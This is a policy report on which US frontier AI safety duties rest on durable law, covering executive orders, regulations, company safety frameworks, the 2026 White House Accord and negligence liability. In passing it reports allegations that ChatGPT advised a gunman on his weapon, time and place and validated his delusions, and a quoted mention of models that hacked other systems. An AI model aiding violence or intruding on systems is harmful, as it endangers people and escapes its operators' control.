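# Which frontier AI safety obligations rest on durable law and which can be withdrawn

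## Which legal instruments can be withdrawn, by whom and how

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best-known American ones. No single law sets out these companies' safety duties to the public. Their duties come from the companies' own promises, presidential orders, federal agency advice and rules, federal and state statutes, and the case law on negligence and defective products that judges have developed over more than a century.

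A president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Donald Trump did this on his first day back in office in January 2025, when he revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. No president can revoke the law of negligence that way. In this report, a duty is durable if neither the president nor the company it binds can end it alone. Durability is separate from strictness, since a weak statute can last for generations and the next president may revoke a demanding order.

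### The ladder of instruments

| Instrument | Who can end it | Procedure | Usual time | Can a court stop the withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company | None | A day | Rarely |
| Agency guidance | The agency | A notice or a vote | Days to weeks | Seldom |
| Executive order | The sitting president | A signature | A day | Not the revocation, but often what agencies do next |
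| Regulation | The agency, or Congress | Notice and comment, or a resolution of Congress | A year or more; weeks through Congress | Yes for the agency, hardly ever for Congress |
| Statute | The legislature | A new statute | Months to years, often never | No, though courts can strike the statute down |
| Common law | Higher courts, or a legislature | A new ruling or a statute | Years | Courts make it, so they can also change it |

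**Company promises.** Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Where no law requires one, the framework is a voluntary commitment that the company can rewrite or delete at any time. The law then applies only indirectly, for instance when a company still advertises a promise it has stopped keeping.

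**Guidance** is an agency's published advice on how it reads the law or means to apply it. It does not bind companies by itself, so the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law governing how federal agencies work, lets agencies issue it without consulting the public. They can generally withdraw it without consultation too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began reviewing its guidance in April 2025 and withdrew 67 documents on 12 May, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

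Agencies removed AI guidance even more quietly. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a law firm's alert, lists documents that disappeared from two agencies' websites within weeks of Trump's return. They include 2022 and 2023 papers in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, explained how hiring software could break the law. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which gave priority to employers' use of AI, stayed in effect because the commission had too few members left to vote to rescind it. That protection lasts only until the president fills the seats.

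A court can seldom help. Withdrawing advice that bound nobody leaves everyone's legal duties where they were, which gives a judge little to restore.

**Executive orders** are a president's written directions, mostly to federal agencies. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, so a president usually needs a statute to bind a private company. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, finds few enforceable rules for how a president issues one. A 1962 order by President John F. Kennedy requires review by the budget office and the attorney general, but a president can skip it without consequence. Any later president can revoke an executive order, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts review the president's own acts directly.

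Courts can review what agencies do to carry out a presidential order. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts threw out a freeze on permits for wind energy because the agencies had offered no reason except that the president had told them to impose it. But courts can step in only if somebody sues. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on shower heads within about a week of a presidential order and gave the same reason, and nobody challenged the repeal. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) suggests this was because almost every shower head on sale already met the old standard.

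### Regulations and the procedure that protects them

A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under statutory authority. A valid regulation has the force of a statute and binds both companies and the agency itself. To issue one, the agency normally has to go through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and anyone may comment. It then publishes a final rule, explains its purpose and answers the significant comments. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The Administrative Procedure Act also counts repealing a rule as rulemaking, so an agency has to go through the same process to repeal a regulation.

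Opponents can then challenge the repeal in court. The Act tells courts to set aside arbitrary agency decisions, and judges review a repeal as closely as a new rule. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), the agency must explain why it is abandoning its old policy. It must also show that the statute permits the new policy, that there are good reasons for it, and that the agency believes it is better. If the agency now disputes the facts behind the old rule, it has to address them, and it must weigh the interests of people who relied on that rule. An agency with a decent argument can still repeal a rule, but a change of president is not enough on its own.

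Repealing a rule will probably take a year or two, longer if it is complicated and longer still if it ends up in court. In a 2009 audit, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that rulemaking took about four years on average across 16 case studies, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. A study summarised by The Regulatory Review found a median of twelve months, and the Cato Institute gives a median of 401 days. These two medians come from larger samples and are a better guide to an ordinary rule, but both count from when the agency announces its proposal and so leave out the drafting.

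The exceptions to notice and comment have been getting wider. An agency may skip advance comment for "good cause", when consulting would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have read this as an emergency power. Rules on foreign affairs are also exempt, which is partly why export rules follow a special procedure. Agencies usually issue good-cause rules as interim final rules, which take effect first and invite comments afterwards. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of the final rules from roughly the administration's first six months had skipped notice and comment.

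One of their cases shows why speed matters more than eventual legality. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used an interim final rule, issued before taking public comments, to push back deadlines in a 2024 rule on emissions from steel plants. Environmental groups sued the same month. In December, after taking comments, the agency replaced the interim rule with an ordinary final rule. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot because, even if the agency had lacked good cause to skip prior comment, the court had no useful remedy left to order. The plants had their delay from the first day, and no judge ruled on whether the EPA had good cause.

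Courts do not always side with the government. In 2026 a district court struck down parts of an interim rule on immigration appeals, rejecting the government's claims that the rule was only procedural and concerned foreign affairs. The government has appealed. The White House has also pressed agencies to repeal, without comment, any regulation they judge unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, but few have tried.

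Congress has a faster route under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a rule with the president's signature. The agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new statute allows it. The Center for Progressive Reform found that 15 such repeals took 48 days on average. One of them, the repeal of a privacy rule for internet providers, took 12 days. Lawmakers long used the Act only against rules from the last months of an outgoing administration, but in 2025 they also used it against older ones. The Act bars most lawsuits over its use. A regulation is therefore more or less durable against a president acting alone, but fairly easy to repeal when the president's party controls Congress.

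### Statutes and common law

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and only another statute can repeal it. Repealing a federal statute takes the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A president cannot repeal one alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, which quotes Congress's researchers. The president has no vote on repealing a state statute. The state's legislature can repeal it, a court can strike it down as unconstitutional, and federal law can displace it, which is called preemption.

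Common law is the law that courts make case by case. It includes most of the law of negligence, which lets people sue a company for damages if its carelessness injures them. Common law ranks below statute, so a legislature can override it with one act, but that takes a majority willing to remove a right people already have. It is otherwise hard to withdraw because the courts of fifty states make it separately, with no single text to repeal. No agency administers it, so a president cannot weaken it by instructing one.

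### A duty on paper and a duty that someone enforces

An agency can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, publishing a proposal or answering public comments. Every enforcement agency has more possible cases than staff, and American law lets each agency decide which violations to pursue, if any. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has already set aside one of its own AI orders. It won the order in 2024 against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and set it aside on 22 December 2025. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the FTC gave two grounds: the facts had never amounted to a violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The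 first ground is a real legal argument, since the agency had acted against a tool for what its users might do with it. Still, the text of section 5 was the same as in 2024, while the commission's membership had changed. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) deals with how that came about. Congress had given FTC commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her 6 to 3.

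Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in the president alone, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The majority said the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had limited President Franklin Roosevelt's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice.

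The ruling concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning extends to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. Sotomayor named the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, among the agencies affected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, the Court left Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in office while her case continues.

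The ruling matters to AI safety mainly because it changes who decides whether to apply the law. It does not repeal section 5, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned general procedural statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act. A president who controls the FTC must therefore still use notice and comment to repeal a regulation, but can immediately have the agency drop a case or decline to open one. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts larger policy swings between administrations. A later president can order the cases brought again, but in practice a duty that only a federal agency can enforce now depends largely on whether the sitting president wants it enforced.

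Other enforcers do not answer to the president. State attorneys general, who are elected in most states, enforce their own state's law, which often includes a state version of the ban on deceptive practices. Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for a government body wherever the law gives them a private right of action. When the EEOC withdrew its guidance on workplace harassment in January 2026, ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Votes to Revoke 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* reminded employers that workers could still sue and that judges would decide what the statute means. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explained how lawyers could still use the 67 withdrawn consumer finance documents in court.

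These enforcers also have limits. Attorneys general have smaller budgets than the companies they would sue. Private plaintiffs generally need an injury before they can sue, which may be too late for the most serious AI risks.

### Five questions to ask of a legal basis

A legal basis is the source of law that makes a duty binding. Five questions help show how strong a legal basis is.

1. **Who can end it?** The answer should name a person or body and a procedure. "Congress, by statute" and "the company, by editing a web page" are very different answers.
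2. **Who can enforce it?** If the only enforcer is a federal agency, the duty can go dormant without anyone ending it. Each enforcer outside the president's control makes that less likely.
3. **Does its content depend on a text that can be withdrawn?** A lasting statute may leave the details to a regulation, or hold a company to its own published framework. The obligation then survives while someone else rewrites what it demands.
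4. **Does it require anything before harm occurs?** A duty to test a model or report an incident applies while there is still time to act. A claim for damages starts with an injury, although the prospect of paying may make a company careful sooner.
5. **What could block it in court?** A state law may fall to preemption, and a law that compels companies to publish things may run into the First Amendment. A regulation may go further than its statute allows, and since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to the agency's own reading of an unclear statute.

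## Executive orders and company promises on frontier AI since 2023

In October 2023 the US government began requiring AI developers to report on the safety of their most powerful models. That requirement lasted just under fifteen months. The White House has since relied on voluntary arrangements for model safety, the latest from September 2026. The companies have also made their own safety promises, and some companies have later rewritten theirs.

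### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on matters ranging from cybersecurity to the discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare that the White House blamed on careless use of AI. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. One section, however, applied directly to companies.

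Under section 4.2, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, or planned to, had to report to the Commerce Department. The threshold was roughly five times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, it was 10^23. The company had to describe its training plans, its safety test results, and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

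The section did not let the government stop a release, so a company could have reported alarming test results and put the model on sale the next day.

Biden used the Defense Production Act to bind companies. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, to steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey military suppliers. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter executives. Republican critics argued that a law about military supply did not cover routine supervision of a civilian technology. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

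In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have implemented the duty in Biden's executive order by requiring quarterly reports. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. A final rule would have stayed in force after the order ended, until the department repealed it through notice and comment.

### What survived the revocation

The reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. By April the White House budget office had replaced Biden's instructions on agencies' own use of AI.

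The AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, survived because it had never depended on the order. Congress had called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of an annual defence act (House Science Committee, 2026). The statute protects the work on the guide, but following the guide is voluntary.

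The AI Safety Institute also remained after the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had set it up in late 2023 to test advanced models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before release. Those agreements were voluntary, so the revocation did not cancel them. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because no statute established the center, the department could close it without an act of Congress.

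The most lasting part of the order may be its 10^26 threshold, which California and New York legislators also used to define frontier models in their own statutes.

Trump's revocation did not change the Defense Production Act either, so a later president could in principle order the same reports again. But most of the Act, including section 705, is temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, and the power exists after that date only while a later extension is in force. A reporting duty based on it can therefore end if a president revokes the order or if Congress lets the power lapse.

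The Act's reach is limited even while it is in force. Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would probably need substantial new legislation, and that existing powers could supply only parts of it. Requiring companies to hand over information is one of the easier parts. Authority to make them wait for approval is much harder to find in a statute written for wartime supply.

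### Executive Order 14409: review by invitation

In 2026 the Trump administration returned to the question of testing models before release. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Taft. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Trump signed less than two weeks after the postponement. The signed version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

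The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the signed text, dated 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things. One is a classified set of tests for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, uses the results to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework through which a developer can

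- ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that category,
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, and
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the government's access comes before even a limited release to selected customers, though many summaries, including those by Taft and by the law firm King & Spalding, describe the window as 30 days before *public* release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks and utilities on 1 March and to everyone else in May, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still be within the framework's terms as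 the order sets them out.

The tests are also narrower than those in Biden's order. They measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

A company that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. Section 3 cites no statute that would let an agency compel anyone, and section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limit applies only to section 3. It does not stop Congress from creating a licence, or a later president from trying to do so under some other power, so it is a little weaker than the explicit ban on an FDA-style system that Tech Policy Press describes. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting AI model oversight, citing the "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

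The order also gives participants little legal protection. Its final section creates no enforceable rights against the United States, so if a developer hands over an unreleased model and it leaks, the developer would have to rely on a separate contract or statute.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates the similarity between the Biden and Trump orders when it describes the result as a full circle in 17 months. Biden's order required companies to send the government reports but gave it no right to the model itself. Trump's order invites companies to hand over the model but does not require them to do anything. It is therefore more intrusive than Biden's for companies that cooperate and has no effect on those that don't.

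*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form with "mandatory implications" and points to the classified benchmarks and the review window as substantial new machinery. This view has some merit. Once the NSA has a method for sorting models, Congress could attach a duty to the label without devising its own method, and a developer that wants federal business may not feel free to refuse. But these are predictions about how others will use the machinery.

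Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. On 9 September, more than a month after the 60-day deadline, advocacy organisations were still asking the White House to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

One part of the order rests on lasting law. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing federal statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Revoking the order would change prosecutors' priorities but not the statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. The series also includes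 Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which targets state AI laws.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted technology executives at a White House lunch and then published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an AFP wire report published by New Vision, describes the accord as under 400 words long, with four substantive points.

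*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the safeguards that companies training and deploying frontier models should have. Internal controls should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from getting into other people's computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

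The reports in this scheme go to the company's own board. None of the four points requires a company to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

Press accounts of who signed differ. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name every signatory: Trump and representatives of six companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Some lists, such as the one by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give Musk's company as xAI and others give SpaceX, but both refer to the same signature because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, which probably explains some of the confusion, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: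 Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The title also varies between accounts. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the same four-point plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Stan, citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg had the idea for the Accord and circulated the draft, and that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. So one of the companies the Accord covers was its main author. The contents may still be good, and safety advocates have long asked for outside auditing. But a company's leading role in the drafting affects how hard the companies will find the terms to follow, and any of them can leave by announcing it or by quietly doing nothing.

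The original text had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, taken from the White House statement. The right-hand column shows what the published terms leave to each company.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
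| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom to appoint and what powers they have |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
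| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check the company's compliance | Whether the meeting happens on time |

The word "aim" in the last row comes from the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The dates are still an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But hiring an auditor shows little about whether the model is safe.

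A company that misses a deadline under the Accord or withdraws from it breaks no law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force took a sterner tone when it started work in October, telling labs to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But the Accord gives the task force no penalties to impose. The White House can put pressure on a company through contracts and in public, but how it uses that power depends on the president's mood, and it could just as easily favour a company that ignores the Accord.

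Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing, and pointed to recent cases in which companies' models had hacked other systems. Basu (2026), in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

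The signatories said that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Until that happens, the best evidence of how the Accord will fare is how similar promises have fared.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The companies promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, using both their own staff and outside testers, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do, share information about risks, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

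The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. No president had ordered the commitments, so Trump had nothing to revoke. They could be enforced only indirectly, through claims under consumer protection law.

Reports on the commitments often give an average compliance score of 52 per cent, which comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They graded all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

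These numbers measure disclosure. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. A zero for weight security therefore means that outsiders had no evidence of compliance, not that they had evidence of a breach. But when nobody enforces a promise, public evidence is about all anyone can use to judge whether it was kept. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord has an auditor, but the auditor's findings do not have to be made public.

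At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Under the most demanding clause, a company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

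Some companies published the frameworks they had promised, though not all on time. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its framework in August 2025. By the end of that year, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of about twenty that had signed.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework combining the best practice from all twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Few companies had stated what would make them pause development, although this was central to the commitments they had signed in Seoul.

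### When a company rewrites its own framework

A company can also keep its framework in place and weaken what it requires. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules.

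The rationale for the rival clause is that one company's restraint protects people less once a competitor has released a dangerous model. But the clause also makes OpenAI's promise depend on the conduct of its least careful competitor, and OpenAI itself judges whether the clause's conditions are met.

Anthropic's change went further. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. This was the best-known commitment of its kind, and other developers modelled their frameworks on it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that promise. *TIME* reported that the company would now consider a delay only if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that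 stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued.

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which makes it stricter on transparency than the old one. Readers who think a unilateral pause was never realistic may prefer it. But in dropping the pause, Anthropic removed the promise most people would have wanted to rely on in an emergency, and no regulator, court or other outside body had a say in the decision.

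When OpenAI changed its framework in 2025, no American statute governed it. When Anthropic changed its policy, California's frontier AI law had been in force for almost two months. The law lets large developers rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with their reasons for it, within 30 days.

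## Negligence law and the duty to take reasonable care

A developer that deletes a promise from its safety framework still has to take reasonable care not to injure people. That duty comes from negligence, the largest branch of tort law, which is the law of civil wrongs. Judges developed negligence law in cases about coaches, railways and factory machines, and it applies to AI developers even though no legislature voted to include them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calls tort liability "an ambient legal phenomenon" in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, because it exists in the background unless a statute removes it.

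In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer for developers and policymakers, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain that the general duty of care covers AI developers by default, including in states with no AI statute. They are much less sure how courts will apply it, especially when someone else misuses a model, and they expect states to differ. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes the stronger claim that tort law will be the main form of governance for these models until legislatures regulate how companies build and release them.

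An American Law Institute project on AI liability may reduce some of the uncertainty. The institute is a private body, and judges often follow its summaries of the common law but don't have to. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as the project's lead drafters.

### The four parts of a claim

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded at least five. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. She is suing both OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, a student her complaint identifies as the gunman. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on his weapon and on the place and time that would put the most people at risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

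To win in negligence, Joshi has to prove four things. If she fails on any of them, she loses that claim.

| Element | What she must show | What she alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI owed care to people in her husband's position | It owed care to users and to anyone else it could foresee being hurt |
| Breach | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would | It lacked adequate safeguards, such as passing alarming conversations to a human reviewer |
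| Causation | The carelessness helped bring about the death, closely enough for the law to count it | ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the shooting |
| Damage | She suffered a kind of loss the law compensates | Her husband's death, and his family's loss of support and companionship |

Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide the other elements of negligence. A company therefore has a strong reason to contest duty first, because if the judge agrees that it owed none, the case ends before a jury hears it and often before the company has to hand over its internal documents.

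The parties will probably also dispute causation. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a student article about several suits over suicides and a killing, Ayanian expects causation to decide the negligence claims and the outcome to depend heavily on the facts of each case. OpenAI can argue that a gunman could have learned how to load a shotgun from a manual. Joshi's better argument is that, as she alleges, months of conversation validated the gunman's delusions and fed his fixation, which a manual doesn't do. Causation may be harder to prove in larger disasters. If an attacker used several companies' models, the victims would have to show which one made a difference.

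### Weighing the precaution against the harm

Judge Learned Hand stated the test for breach as a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P must be the reduction in probability.

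Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $10 million (0.001 × $10 billion). If the developer declined to add it, a court would have good grounds to find a breach, even though the loss would fall on strangers rather than the developer.

The result depends on a probability that nobody knows well for new kinds of AI accident. If the safeguard cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.01 percentage points, it saves an expected $1 million and the company may reasonably skip it. The safeguard breaks even at a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether it achieves that.

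The burden of a precaution also includes more than its price. Joshi's lawyers want OpenAI to pass high-risk conversations to a human, who could decide whether to call the police. If a filter wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 on a service with 800 million users, it would send 80,000 innocent people's private conversations to a reviewer. A court would have to consider that loss of privacy, as well as every other shooting and suicide the filter might prevent.

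Jurors seldom see the Hand formula. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the lawyers argue about cost and risk to help answer that question.

### Evidence of reasonable care

Most jurors don't know how a careful AI company behaves, so each side offers standards for comparison. The most common is industry custom. A company that skips a test all its competitors run will struggle to explain why, and the RAND primer warns that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability. Evidence that a company followed custom carries less weight. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole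 industry can lag behind what care requires. Frontier developers can therefore be liable for a bad practice even if they all adopt it, although a general decline in standards would make a plaintiff's case harder to prove.

Government guidance can also serve as evidence in a negligence case. A plaintiff's expert can cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to show that the company ignored publicly available advice. If the Commerce Department withdrew the framework, the plaintiff could no longer present it as current government guidance, and the company's lawyer would tell the jury that the government had changed its mind. That could matter in a close case. But the expert could still testify that the same tests were cheap and well known, and could still use the old document to show what the company knew when it made its choices. The withdrawal would not change the burden of taking precautions,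 the probability of harm or the size of the loss, which are B, P and L in the Hand formula.

A company's own safety framework is also evidence, mainly of what the company thought was dangerous and what it thought it could do about it. Courts generally don't treat an internal rule as the legal standard, because that would punish companies that set themselves high standards. For example, someone injured by a later Anthropic model could show the jury the company's 2023 policy, with its since-dropped promise to pause training, as proof that Anthropic once considered a pause workable. Anthropic would answer that a unilateral pause helps nobody, and the jury could believe either side.

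To prove breach, a plaintiff has to find out what the company did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy around safety testing makes liability hard to establish, and proposes standard safety documentation modelled on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Joshi's lawyers had to build their case for breach largely from public material. They cite METR's complaint that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than earlier ones, and press reports that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's head of safety systems said testing had become more efficient. This evidence suggests haste, but its connection to the shooting is weak, because METR tests for catastrophic capabilities and OpenAI published its safety report on the two models the day before the attack, after most of the conversations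 in question.

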